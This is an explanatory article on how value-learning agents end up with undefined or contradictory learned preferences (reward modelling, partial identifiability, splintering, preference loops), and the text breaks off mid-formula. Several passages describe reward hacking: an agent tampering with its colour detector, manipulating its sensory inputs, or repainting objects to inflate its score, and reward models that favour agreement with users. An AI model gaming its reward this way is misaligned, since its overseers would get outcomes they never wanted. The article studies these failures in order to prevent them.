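# Undefined and inconsistent preferences in value-learning agents: how they arise, how to detect them, and what the agent should do

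## What a value-learning agent learns, and what can be missing from it

A value-learning agent is an AI system that infers what people want from evidence such as their choices, ratings or demonstrations, and acts on those inferences. Engineers use this approach when nobody can write the goal down directly. For example, most people can tell a helpful answer from an unhelpful one, or a clean table from a dirty one, but few could write a formula that does so from words or camera pixels. The agent usually represents the inferred preferences as a reward function, which gives each situation or outcome a number that is higher the more people want it.

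Sometimes that number has no basis, because the evidence doesn't bear on the situation at hand or because the people who supplied it have no determinate view themselves. In either case, the preference is undefined. Preferences can also be inconsistent, meaning that no single ranking can satisfy all of them, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The agent can still compute a reward and pursue it. Work on the problem draws on machine learning and on an older literature in philosophy and economics about what a preference is and whether people always have one.

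### Learning from demonstrations and from comparisons

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018), the system first learns a reward function, which specifies what to achieve. It then learns how to achieve it by training a policy (the rule the agent uses to pick actions) to maximize that reward. The gaps that matter here arise in the first step, when the system learns the reward function.

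A value-learning agent can learn from demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, a person performs a task and an algorithm searches for a reward function that would explain what the person did. Because people make mistakes, the algorithm needs an assumption about how behaviour relates to reward. The most common one, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the choice's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β approaches infinity the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. Suppose a commuter takes the river road instead of the motorway on nine mornings out of ten. With β set to 1, the algorithm gives the river road a reward ln 9, or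 about 2.2, higher than the motorway's.

People cannot demonstrate a task they cannot perform, such as controlling a many-jointed robot shaped nothing like a human. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons instead. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and marked the better clip in each pair. One neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their answers, while another learned to act so as to earn the predicted reward. The contractors compared new clips as the agent learned. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for most of the simulated-robot and Atari tasks. About an hour was enough to teach behaviours such as a backflip, for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand. Developers of language models now use the same method with pairs of written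 answers instead of clips.

The link between scores and answers is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In the form that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives, with r for the reward function, it reads:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, then exp(−1) is about 0.37 and the probability is 1/1.37, or about 0.73, so the model predicts that A will win about 73 comparisons in 100. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 0.5. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard training procedure, which adjusts the network until its scores make the recorded human answers as probable as possible.

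The two ways of learning are closely related. For a choice between two options with β = 1, the Boltzmann rule reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reviews the alignment of language models as a case of inverse reinforcement learning. Both methods also assign a single number to each outcome, and using this format involves assumptions about the people whose preferences it is supposed to describe.

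### What a ranking requires

A ranking must be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any options A and B, the person prefers A, prefers B, or finds them equally good. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. A reward function assigns each option a real number, and the ordering of real numbers is always complete and transitive. A reward function therefore represents a person's preferences as complete and transitive even if they are not.

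People's preferences often lack one or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry illustrates incompleteness with someone who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda go extinct. Many such gaps are harmless. A person who prefers A to B, C, D and E doesn't need to rank the other four while A is available. But an agent will need that ranking in a situation where A is unavailable.

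The entry's example for transitivity has three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. A buyer prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is prettier and the other balls are equally attractive. For the same kind of reason, she prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue one. Each preference has a good reason, but together they form a loop. No set of scores can reproduce such a loop, as *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) notes, because box 1 would have to score higher than itself. Practitioners fit the formula anyway, according to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), and the fit still produces scores.

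### Incomparable is different from equally good

When someone prefers neither of two options, it is tempting to record a tie. Philosophers have a test that shows why this can be a mistake. Joseph Raz's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* entry retells, is a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist and finds neither better. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one. To most people it does not seem to be. So the careers were never equally good to begin with, and they are incomparable in the sense that neither is preferred and there is no tie either. (The entry itself calls such pairs "incommensurable" and keeps "incomparable" for a stricter notion.)

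To illustrate the test with numbers, suppose each option is scored on income and free time, and a person prefers one option to another exactly when it is at least as good on both criteria and better on at least one. She has no exchange rate between the two. Let x = (3, 1) and y = (1, 3). She prefers neither, since x has more income and y has more free time. Now improve x slightly to x+ = (3.2, 1.2). She prefers x+ to x, but still doesn't prefer it to y, which has far more free time. If x and y were equally good to her, she would prefer x+ to both.

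A reward function cannot express this pattern. Adding up the criteria gives x and y 4 points each and x+ 4.4 points. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a probability of 0.5 for x over y, which looks like a tie, and about 0.6 for x+ over y, which looks like a mild preference. The person neither considers x and y tied nor prefers x+ to y. Other weights would change the figures, but any single score that ranks x+ above x, as she does, must place at least one of them above or below y.

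Philosophers disagree about whether the test reveals true incomparability. Some hold that careers like Raz's do have a ranking and that the chooser does not know it. Others think "better than" may be vague, with borderline cases like those of "bald". *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the test cannot tell this kind of indeterminacy from incomparability. Ruth Chang argues for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". An agent's designer can leave most of this dispute open, but it matters in practice whether the person simply does not know her ranking. If so, more information could in principle reveal it. On the other readings, she might know everything relevant and still be unable to rank the options.

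### A number for every input

In the 2017 experiments, contractors comparing two clips could answer that they preferred the first, preferred the second, found them equally good, or were unable to compare them. Christiano and colleagues recorded "equally good" as a 50/50 preference and left every "unable to compare" answer out of the data. Their reward function still scored the clips in the excluded comparisons, based on what it had learned from other pairs, because it assigned a real number to every combination of observation and action.

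Current systems work the same way. The reward model is often a language model with a "scalar head", a final layer that outputs one number, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The model produces a number for any text that fits into it. It has no separate output for "undefined", and no particular number can serve as one. Zero can't mean "undefined" because the formula uses only differences between rewards, which makes the zero point arbitrary. A predicted probability of 0.5 can't either, because it could result from equally good options, incomparable options, evenly split raters, or training data that never covered the question.

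A fitted Bradley-Terry model predicts a preference for any pair of items, including pairs that nobody compared. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that these predictions converge on the true preferences, given enough data and preferences that the formula can represent, but their proof covers only the pairs that the data compare. Suppose people compared A with B, and C with D, but made no comparisons across the two groups. Scores of 2 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D might fit the answers perfectly. Scores of 2, 1, 5 and 4 would fit them equally well, since the differences within each group are the same. Yet the first set of scores predicts a tie between A and C, and the second predicts that C will be preferred to A 95 times in 100. A large network, unlike this example, which scores each item separately, applies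 what it learned about one group to the other through features that they share. The resulting prediction may be right, but the comparisons can't be used to check it.

Some alternatives partly address this problem. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) presents a variant that replaces the formula's fixed curve with one that can take any shape as long as it never decreases. The curve can then be flat at 0.5, and the model can report a tie as "undecidable" when there are too few comparisons to rank a pair. This helps when data are sparse, although two equally strong items also produce 0.5. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend formats that leave room for gaps, such as a separate score for each value or an interval instead of a single number. An ordinary reward model's score does not show the gap, so finding it requires examining the training data, other models fitted to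 the same data, or the people themselves.

### Three cases

An undefined or inconsistent preference can come about in three ways, and a remedy for one may be useless for another.

In case 1, the person has a preference but the agent lacks evidence of it. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a training set that labels scenes of happy people as good and scenes of pointless suffering as bad. The simplest rule that fits these labels may place a high value on anything human-shaped that says it is happy, including cheap animatronic dolls. People would reject the dolls at once, but nobody thought to include one in the training set. Soares lists as an open problem how a system could identify the dimensions on which its data give little information.

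In case 2, the person has no settled preference for the evidence to reveal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security without political freedom. They also cite empirical work finding that people have incomplete preferences. Some unsettled preferences might settle in more than one way. A commenter on the essay *What is ambitious value learning?* supposes that a person who hears only one of two convincing moral arguments could end up with different life goals than if she had heard only the other.

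Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, separates genuine preferences that people have not expressed in enough detail (case 1) from preferences that are fundamentally underdefined (case 2). More human feedback helps with the first kind but is not enough for the second, where the agent needs some way to resolve the ambiguity. Some preferences fall between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes incomplete preferences that a person could complete in exactly one way by learning more or thinking harder. This looks like case 2 because the person cannot answer today, but there is an answer to find, as in case 1.

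In case 3 the preferences exist but conflict, either within one person, like the buyer of ornaments, or between several people. Reasonable raters can disagree about which of two answers is better, and a reward model usually learns from their pooled judgments. If 70 per cent of raters always choose A and the rest always choose B, the pooled record is the same as that of a single person who picks A 70 per cent of the time. Either way, the fitted scores differ by about 0.85, which represents a mild preference that no rater in the divided group holds.

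### Unfamiliar inputs and removable uncertainty

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the inputs on which developers trained the system. For example, a legal contract is OOD for a reward model trained on answers to cookery questions. Pukdee and colleagues measured the effect of a milder mismatch by training simple reward models on four collections of comparisons and testing them all on one of the four, a set of general instructions. The model trained on that collection ranked 82 per cent of test pairs correctly, compared with 74 and 75 per cent for two models trained mainly on safety-related comparisons. The "correct" answers came from another reward model, so the figures measure agreement with that model and not directly with people.

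People can have defined preferences about situations that are out of distribution (OOD). For example, they have a firm view of the animatronic dolls, which are unlike anything in their training set. A preference may also be missing in a very familiar situation, such as choosing between two careers.

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more evidence could remove. If a rater has chosen A twice and B twice, four answers are too few to tell whether she finds them equally good or slightly prefers one. Irreducible uncertainty remains however much evidence is collected. If she finds A and B equally good and picks at random, four thousand answers are enough to estimate her 0.5 probability of choosing A almost exactly, but they don't make her next answer any easier to predict.

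Case 1 is epistemic uncertainty, at least in principle, because the right question would reveal the missing preference. Case 2 fits neither definition well. Someone torn between freedom and security will pick one if an interviewer insists, and enough interviews would show how often she picks each. The agent could then accurately predict her answers under pressure, but she would still have no settled preference for it to act on.

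## How training evidence leaves a preference undefined

### Gaps in the training data

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut imagines a robot that learns to make coffee on a worktop holding only mugs and ingredients. After deployment, the robot finds a vase there. The training data are equally consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. Most owners would want the vase left intact, so this is case 1, in which people have a preference but the agent lacks evidence of it.

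Suppose the robot's reward is 10 points for a cup of coffee, minus 1 point for each minute spent, plus w points for each broken vase. No vase broke during training, so each training run's score is the same whether w is −100, 0 or 5. On the cluttered worktop, however, these values lead to very different behaviour. Even at w = 0, the robot will knock the vase over if going around it would take a few extra seconds.

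Comparisons between clips can also leave w undefined. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that comparisons reveal only the weights that affect a difference in reward. If no clip contains a vase, w drops out of every difference.

Plaut accepts that developers could deal with vases by adding them to the training data, but he argues that nobody can cover every situation in advance. The world also keeps changing, so an agent will meet some situations that did not exist when its developers trained it.

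A preference can also be left undefined for a feature that was visible throughout training. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone teaching a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee. The teacher pays little attention to how close the mug comes to a human, because people can only attend to so much at once. The paper models this using the Boltzmann rule with a separate β for each feature. If β is 0 for the distance to the human, the demonstrations are equally likely however much the teacher cares about that distance.

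This kind of gap can be worse than the missing vase. If the mug happened to pass close to the human in most demonstrations, an algorithm that assumes the teacher was equally careful about every feature may infer that the teacher wants the mug there. It would then assign high confidence to a wrong answer, even though the demonstrations contain no useful evidence about that feature.

### Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

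The general name for this problem is partial identifiability. The data narrow the reward down to a set of candidates without singling one out. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses the term "feasible set" for the remaining candidates. The intuition, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), is that people can have different reasons for doing the same thing.

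More data of the same kind may not help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows which reward functions would remain candidates even with infinite data. In the paper's notation, f is the process that turns a reward function into data. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can separate R₁ from R₂. The function g computes whatever the engineer wants from the reward, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if g(R₁) = g(R₂) whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂).

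Some ambiguity passes this test. Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state. This changes the return of every trajectory from the same start by the same amount. The best policy therefore stays the same, and an engineer doesn't need to know which of these reward functions is the true one.

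Skalse and colleagues prove that neither demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational person nor comparisons between whole trajectories constrain the reward for transitions that are unreachable in the training environment. This does no harm until the agent moves to an environment where such a transition can happen. Comparing short clips that start from any state, including states the agent would never reach by itself, would determine many of these rewards. In the vase example, the developers would still have to think of putting a vase in one of the clips.

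Two reward functions that fit the training evidence equally well can value the same action differently after even a small change in the environment. Suppose that carrying a full cup leads to a spill 10 per cent of the time during training. One reward function gives 1 point for a dry carry and −9 for a spill, and another gives 0 for both. Both average 0 points per carry, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0. Boltzmann-rational demonstrations depend only on such averages, so they would look the same under either reward function. On a slippery floor where half of all carries end in a spill, the averages become −4 and 0, so carrying the cup looks harmless only under the second reward function.

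Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Wherever the probabilities of outcomes differ between training and deployment, for any chosen average value, some reward function fits the demonstrations perfectly and has that average value in deployment. The result requires a reward that can depend on the outcome of an action as well as on the action. Comparing a spill with a dry carry would settle this case, so the choice of data source matters.

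When several candidates fit the data, the algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some solutions over others, largely determines which one it learns. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) likewise states that when a language model's reward is underspecified, the behaviours that earn it depend on the training examples and the model's inductive biases. The results can be poor. For example, *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) cites work on reward models that favour certain keywords, longer answers or agreement with the user, regardless of quality.

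These proofs also assume that people behave exactly as the algorithm's model predicts, which Skalse and Abate argue is unrealistic. For example, standard models discount future rewards at a constant rate, while behavioural research suggests that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, meaning that a reward's value drops steeply over short delays and more gently afterwards. An algorithm that assumes a constant rate may therefore mistake impatience for a preference.

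Learning the model of behaviour from the same data doesn't remove the problem. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that learning the reward and the behavioural model together always allows degenerate solutions when the algorithm favours simple explanations. For example, a person who steers around a vase may want it intact and act accordingly, or she may want it broken and reliably do the opposite of what she wants. Her behaviour fits both explanations. People reject the second at once, but they do so using knowledge that her behaviour doesn't contain.

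### Splintering

Sometimes the training data contain plenty of evidence about a preference, but several features always occur together, so the agent cannot tell from the data which of them matters. For example, a video-game agent trained on levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end may learn to run right rather than to get the coin. When such features stop occurring together, a concept or reward can lose its single meaning, which Armstrong calls splintering.

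His main example, adapted from Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a machine that sorts objects. In training, every "rube" is red, smooth, cubic and dark, and every "blegg" is blue, furred, egg-shaped and glowing. The machine should earn 1 point for a rube and 0 for a blegg.

Armstrong writes the agent's model of the world as M = {F, E, Q}. F is the set of features, such as colour and shape. E is the set of environments in which the model is valid. Q is a probability distribution that lets the agent predict some facts from others, such as an object's shape from its colour. In a model of Newtonian mechanics, F would include mass and velocity, and E would cover only conditions in which relativistic and quantum effects are negligible.

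A model M* = {F*, E*, Q*} is a refinement of M if it covers everything that M covers and is at least as good by some criterion, such as accuracy or simplicity. A map q takes environments in E*₀, a part of the new model, to the corresponding environments in the old one. Several new environments can map to the same old one. For example, a simple gas model may describe a litre of gas by its temperature and pressure alone, while a more detailed model also distinguishes nitrogen from oxygen, and q discards that detail.

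The agent now needs a version of the old reward R for the new model. Armstrong calls R* a refactoring of R if it matches R wherever the old model applied, that is, if R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every e* in E*₀. Many rewards can meet this condition. The table shows how two such rewards score four objects, counting each feature as 1 if the object has it and 0 if not.

| Object | Count red | Cube + 0.5 smooth + 0.5 dark − red |
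|---|---|---|
| Rube | 1 | 1 |
| Blegg | 0 | 0 |
| Red, furred, dark cube | 1 | 0.5 |
| Blue, smooth, dark cube | 0 | 2 |

Both formulas fit the training objects perfectly. The second subtracts a point for being red, but a rube's other features add 2 points, so the total is still 1. Any four weights that add up to 1 would also fit. The formulas disagree about the blue cube, which is worthless under the first and worth twice as much as a rube under the second. An agent maximizing the second reward could double its score by painting its rubes blue.

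The flaw in the second formula has no effect as long as the features occur together. In one of Armstrong's cases, the agent can see only an object's colour. If the object is red, the agent can use Q to infer that it is probably also smooth, cubic and dark, and the formula still gives it 1 point. Good performance on ordinary rubes and bleggs is therefore no evidence that the agent has learned the right reward.

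The definition of a refactoring is too broad, because it allows rewards like "Count every red object except the one that arrives next Tuesday", which also matches the training data. If such rewards counted as refactorings, almost any change to the world would splinter every reward. Armstrong therefore considers only "natural" refactorings, which must approximately match the old reward where the old model applied and have a simple definition in terms of the new features. A refinement splinters a reward when the reward has natural refactorings that substantially disagree with each other.

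Adding features doesn't always splinter the reward. If the agent learns to distinguish red from reddish-purple, but both shades occur only on smooth, dark cubes, the natural refactorings of the reward still assign the same rewards. The reward splinters only once the agent's model includes environments where these refactorings assign different rewards.

Splintering can also go unnoticed if the agent updates its reward one step at a time. Suppose its first model contains only colour, so it learns to count red objects. It applies this reward in a wider environment and later adds shape to its model. All the red objects in training were cubes, so "count cubes" would have fitted just as well, but the agent can miss this because "count red" still means the same thing at each step. Armstrong therefore recommends comparing each new model directly with the training environment, not with the most recent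 version of the reward.

Whether a splintered reward has a correct continuation depends on the people behind it. If a factory sorts rubes for the palladium inside them, its owner can say what to do with a blue cube, so the problem belongs to case 1. Armstrong also gives the example of "honour", which once seemed a single thing and now covers reputation, chastity, integrity and more. In another example, "happiness", he asks whether someone without continuity of experience could be happy and concludes that the question has no answer yet. That problem belongs to case 2 because people would have to decide how to extend the concept.

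### What counts as simple

The definition of splintering depends heavily on what counts as "simple". Armstrong acknowledges that his terms are loose and suggests measuring degrees of naturalness instead of drawing a sharp line. The reward in the sorting example splinters even under a strict standard that allows only single-feature rewards, because the red, furred, dark cube earns 1 point if the reward is based on colour, shape or darkness, and 0 if it is based on texture.

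Other cases depend on how the agent describes the world. Suppose three systems sort objects that are either red or blue and either cubes or eggs, and each system has two yes-or-no features:

- System 1 records whether an object is red and whether it is a cube.
- System 2 records whether it is red and whether it is "matched", meaning that it is a red cube or a blue egg.
- System 3 records whether it is a cube and whether it is matched.

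All three systems have the same information, because each system's pair of features identifies any of the four kinds of object. In training, every object is matched. System 1 has two single-feature rewards that fit the data, "count red" and "count cubes". They score blue cubes differently, so the reward splinters. For System 2, the only single-feature reward that fits is "count red", since it needs both features to describe a cube. For System 3, the only one is "count cubes". By the single-feature standard, neither System 2 nor System 3 has a splintered reward, yet they give a blue cube opposite scores.

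Nothing in M = {F, E, Q} rules out features like "matched", which a person would dismiss as artificial. A neural network learns its internal features in training, and they need not resemble human ones. Armstrong similarly notes that it matters whether a new feature is "temperature" or "divergence from standard temperatures". His framework explains what splintering is once someone has chosen a measure of simplicity, but it doesn't supply the measure. Designers face a similar choice when they decide which rival reward functions a method will compare.

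### When the agent's picture of the world changes

A reward can also refer to things that a better model of the world does not contain. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects in its model. In the paper's example, an agent must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model that may not refer to atoms. The old goal has no meaning in the new model until someone translates it.

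De Blanc proposes a way to carry a utility function over from an agent's old model of the world to a new one. Let U be the utility function, which gives each state in the old model a number, and let φ map each state in the new model to a probability distribution over the old states. The agent can then value a new state by taking the expected value of U over that distribution. To choose φ, a program looks for translations in both directions that make the two models simulate each other as closely as possible. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the prediction back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar observations.

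He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a four-cell corridor. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the program mapped each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. It mapped the middle cell to the old second cell with probability 0.503 and to the old third cell with probability 0.496. The translated goal gave 1 point for standing at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as most people would expect.

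This goal was easy to translate because it concerned an end of the corridor, which the agent can see. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells, the same φ would give the new fourth cell 1 point and the middle cell 0.496. The programmer never considered a corridor with five cells, so the 0.496 comes entirely from the method of translation and doesn't mean that the programmer half wants the agent to stand in the middle.

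De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for a certain class of models and takes too much computation for large ones. It also chooses the translation that best preserves predictions, which may not be what the programmer cares about. For example, if a person and a mechanical replica behaved identically, this criterion would give no reason to treat them differently.

One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal in terms of the agent's own sensory inputs, which remain the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this option because programmers want an agent to bring about changes in the world, and sensory inputs are only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

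### New inputs and new models

Armstrong presents splintering partly as a way of understanding out-of-distribution behaviour. Koen Holtman, a researcher commenting on the proposal, objected that encountering new inputs is different from revising one's model. His example was an image classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs, which learns to tell them apart by colour. When it is later shown a white cat, it is out of distribution, but its features and probabilities haven't changed. Holtman also pointed out that in most deep neural networks only the parameters change, never the set of features. He suggested treating distribution shift as something that happens to an agent, and splintering as a change a machine-learning system makes to itself.

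Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since lessons from one situation might apply to the other. Holtman answered that it matters for prevention. Engineers can prepare for unfamiliar inputs by improving the agent's environment or giving it a way to detect that it has left the training distribution. They can guard against harmful revisions by changing the learning system so that dangerous kinds of splintering become less likely. He agreed that the remedies, such as switching the agent off, may be much the same once it is in trouble. Armstrong replied that he was mainly interested in what an agent could do for itself at that point, ideally without anyone switching it off.

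Armstrong's framework can describe the classifier if E grows while F stays fixed. Colour and shape both fit the training labels but disagree on the white cat. The resulting ambiguity is the same whichever event caused it. But one of Armstrong's own examples supports Holtman's view on prevention. In it, the sorting machine gains a metal sensor. All the rubes in training contained palladium, but the machine now learns that many rubes outside the training set contain vanadium. These are still red, smooth, dark cubes, so a detector that checks only the original features would find nothing unusual about them, even though the new model has made the reward ambiguous.

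Holtman suggests preventing splintering by defining the reward using only features that every later model will keep, namely sensor readings and motor commands. This avoids translation, but it is open to de Blanc's objection about manipulation. It can also leave the original ambiguity in place. If the colour detector never failed during training, "the object is red" and "the detector reports red" fit the data equally well. An agent that learned the second could earn reward by tampering with the detector.

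### Unstable extrapolation

The Bradley-Terry formula's predictions about pairs that nobody compared can also be very fragile. Let p be the probability that people prefer A to B, and q the probability that they prefer B to C. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show that the formula then implies:

P(A preferred to C) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)(1 − q) / (pq))

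Suppose A and C are both decent answers to a question, and B is a terrible one. Nobody compares A with C directly. People choose A over B 99 per cent of the time, so p = 0.99, and B over C 1 per cent of the time, so q = 0.01. The formula gives a probability of 0.50 that A is preferred to C. If p falls to 0.98, that probability drops to 0.33. With 100 comparisons of A and B, a single changed choice would cause this drop. The model's prediction about two decent answers therefore depends on how often raters mistakenly chose the terrible one.

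This happens because the score difference changes faster as a probability approaches 0 or 1. Raising a probability from 0.50 to 0.51 increases the score difference by only about 0.04, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 increases it by about 0.70. The effect almost disappears with weaker preferences. If p = 0.60 and q = 0.40, the formula again predicts 0.50, and lowering p to 0.59 lowers the prediction only to 0.49.

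Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this sensitivity grows without limit as preferences become more extreme, and that it affects a wide class of models based on score differences. Randomness in training can have the same effect as a change in the data. In one of their examples, two models learn p = 0.9999 and p = 0.9801 from data in which p is 0.99, and both learn q = 0.02. The formula then gives a probability of preferring A to C of about 0.995 for the first model (the paper prints 0.96) and about 0.50 for the second.

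To see whether trained language models behave similarly, Xu and Kankanhalli trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with direct preference optimization. This method fits a language model to comparisons without training a separate reward model. The data contained invented preferences among a dog, a cat and a bird. The first animal won 99 per cent of its comparisons with the second, and the researchers varied how often the second beat the third. No example compared the first with the third. They then asked each trained model for its preferences 200 times. Comparatively small changes in the data could move the probability of preferring one animal to another from near 0 to near 1.

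Some of the large changes occurred where the theory doesn't predict them. Xu and Kankanhalli suspect that the model's existing biases and optimization difficulties are responsible. The experiment is therefore better evidence that extrapolated preferences can be unstable than that the formula explains each case. It is also limited to one small model and artificial data about three animals.

Developers could collect rankings of three or more options, which Xu and Kankanhalli find less sensitive but more expensive. They could also weaken extreme preferences during training, although a developer may want a model to be nearly certain that a dangerous answer is worse than a safe one. Xu and Kankanhalli's analysis assumes that a single set of scores can represent people's preferences.

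That assumption may become harder to satisfy as reward models improve at telling answers apart. Dong and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, divide a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One part comes from failing to distinguish between answers, and it shrinks as the model's internal representation becomes richer. The other comes from comparisons that no single score can rank consistently, and it grows because a richer representation exposes more of them. In the Christmas ornament example, a model that records only the number of balls in each box treats all three boxes as identical, so it can give them equal scores without conflict. A model that also records how pretty each ball is can tell the boxes apart, but no single score can then fit the buyer's loop of preferences.

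## Finding contradictions in learned preferences

### Where contradictions come from

The simplest contradiction is a loop, like the ornament buyer's preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A. A loop in training comparisons can come from noisy answers, the wording or order of the questions, or pooling answers from people who disagree, so developers who find one can't conclude that anyone holds contradictory preferences.

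Noise produces many loops when preferences are weak. Suppose a rater prefers A to B and B to C, and her answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula. If she picks her preferred option 60 per cent of the time in each of those pairs, she picks A over C 69 per cent of the time. When she answers each question once, her three answers form a loop about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for coin tosses. If she picks her preferred option 90 per cent of the time in those two pairs, the figure falls to 2 per cent. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, cite psychological research consistent with this, which found that people's loops mostly involve options they value almost equally and that gross violations of transitivity are rare once the analysis allows for noise.

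The questions themselves can also create a loop. Suppose an indifferent rater always picks whichever option comes first, and the form lists A before B, B before C, and C before A. Her answers will form a loop, and repeating the same form will reproduce it. Wording can have similar effects. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list framing effects and anchoring (the pull of an earlier figure on a later judgment) among the systematic departures from rational choice, which the Boltzmann rule's random errors don't capture.

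Pooling people's preferences can produce a loop even if each person is consistent. Suppose Ann ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cara ranks them C, A, B. Ann and Cara prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cara prefer C to A, so a two-to-one majority supports each step of the loop. This is the Condorcet paradox. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, point out that one person who judges by several criteria can end up with the same kind of loop.

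Pooling cannot explain every loop. Any consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the loop's three steps, so if the same mix of people answers all three questions, the three percentages cannot add up to more than 200. Ann, Ben and Cara reach that limit with 66.7 per cent for each step. Three majorities of 70 per cent add up to 210, so either some individuals contradict themselves or the answers depend on the wording or order of the questions. With 100 answers per pair, the excess could still be due to chance, but with 1,000 that is very unlikely.

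### How a reward model hides a loop

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 70 comparisons out of 100. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three options the same score, so it predicts a 50 per cent chance of winning for each option in every pair. This is the best fit because it makes the expected number of wins match the actual number for every option. Each option wins 70 comparisons against one rival and 30 against the other, or 100 out of 200.

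A strong contradiction therefore produces the same scores as complete indifference. An agent using these scores would treat the options as interchangeable, so it might give people A when C was available, even though 70 per cent of the answers favoured C over A.

The training loss doesn't reveal the problem either. The model's average loss on these data is 0.693, which is what it would get by predicting 50 per cent every time. A model that could predict 70 per cent for each step would reach 0.611. A developer who saw only the 0.693 would need the raw counts to tell whether people were indifferent or the formula had failed.

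### Repeating, reordering and rewording questions

The simplest test is to ask the same question again. If a rater picks A over B in 14 answers out of 20, she may well have no preference, since someone choosing at random would pick A at least 14 times about 6 per cent of the time. Repetition works less well when the rater remembers her earlier answers. It can also mislead when the rater is a language model at temperature 0. At that setting the model almost always gives its most likely answer, so even a very weak preference can produce 20 identical answers.

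The next test is to swap the order of the options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, presenting each pair in both orders. When the choice was between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever option came first. It always picked the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model picks the first option to express indifference. They support this by showing that averaging over both orders, which turns such answers into a 50/50 split, makes the model's other choices easier to predict.

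Their interpretation is plausible, but a forced choice cannot distinguish indifference from incomparability. Raising the $3,000 to $3,100 would be a better test than raising it to $10,000, because a slight improvement should break a true tie. Developers should keep the answers for each order as well as the average, because an average of 0.5 could mean either that the order decided every answer or that the answers varied at random.

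The third test is to paraphrase the question. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into seven languages, changed the phrasing, punctuation and option labels, and inserted the questions into long software-engineering logs. The rankings from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated. Even when the correlation across hundreds of outcomes is high, the order of close outcomes can reverse. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that the models it covers were coherent about the economic content of a choice, but that economically irrelevant features could still affect their answers.

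### Counting loops

Once the answers are stable, developers can count the triples that form loops. If every pair among n options has a majority winner, the number of cyclic triples is

N = n(n² − 1)/24 − (1/8) × Σ dᵢ²

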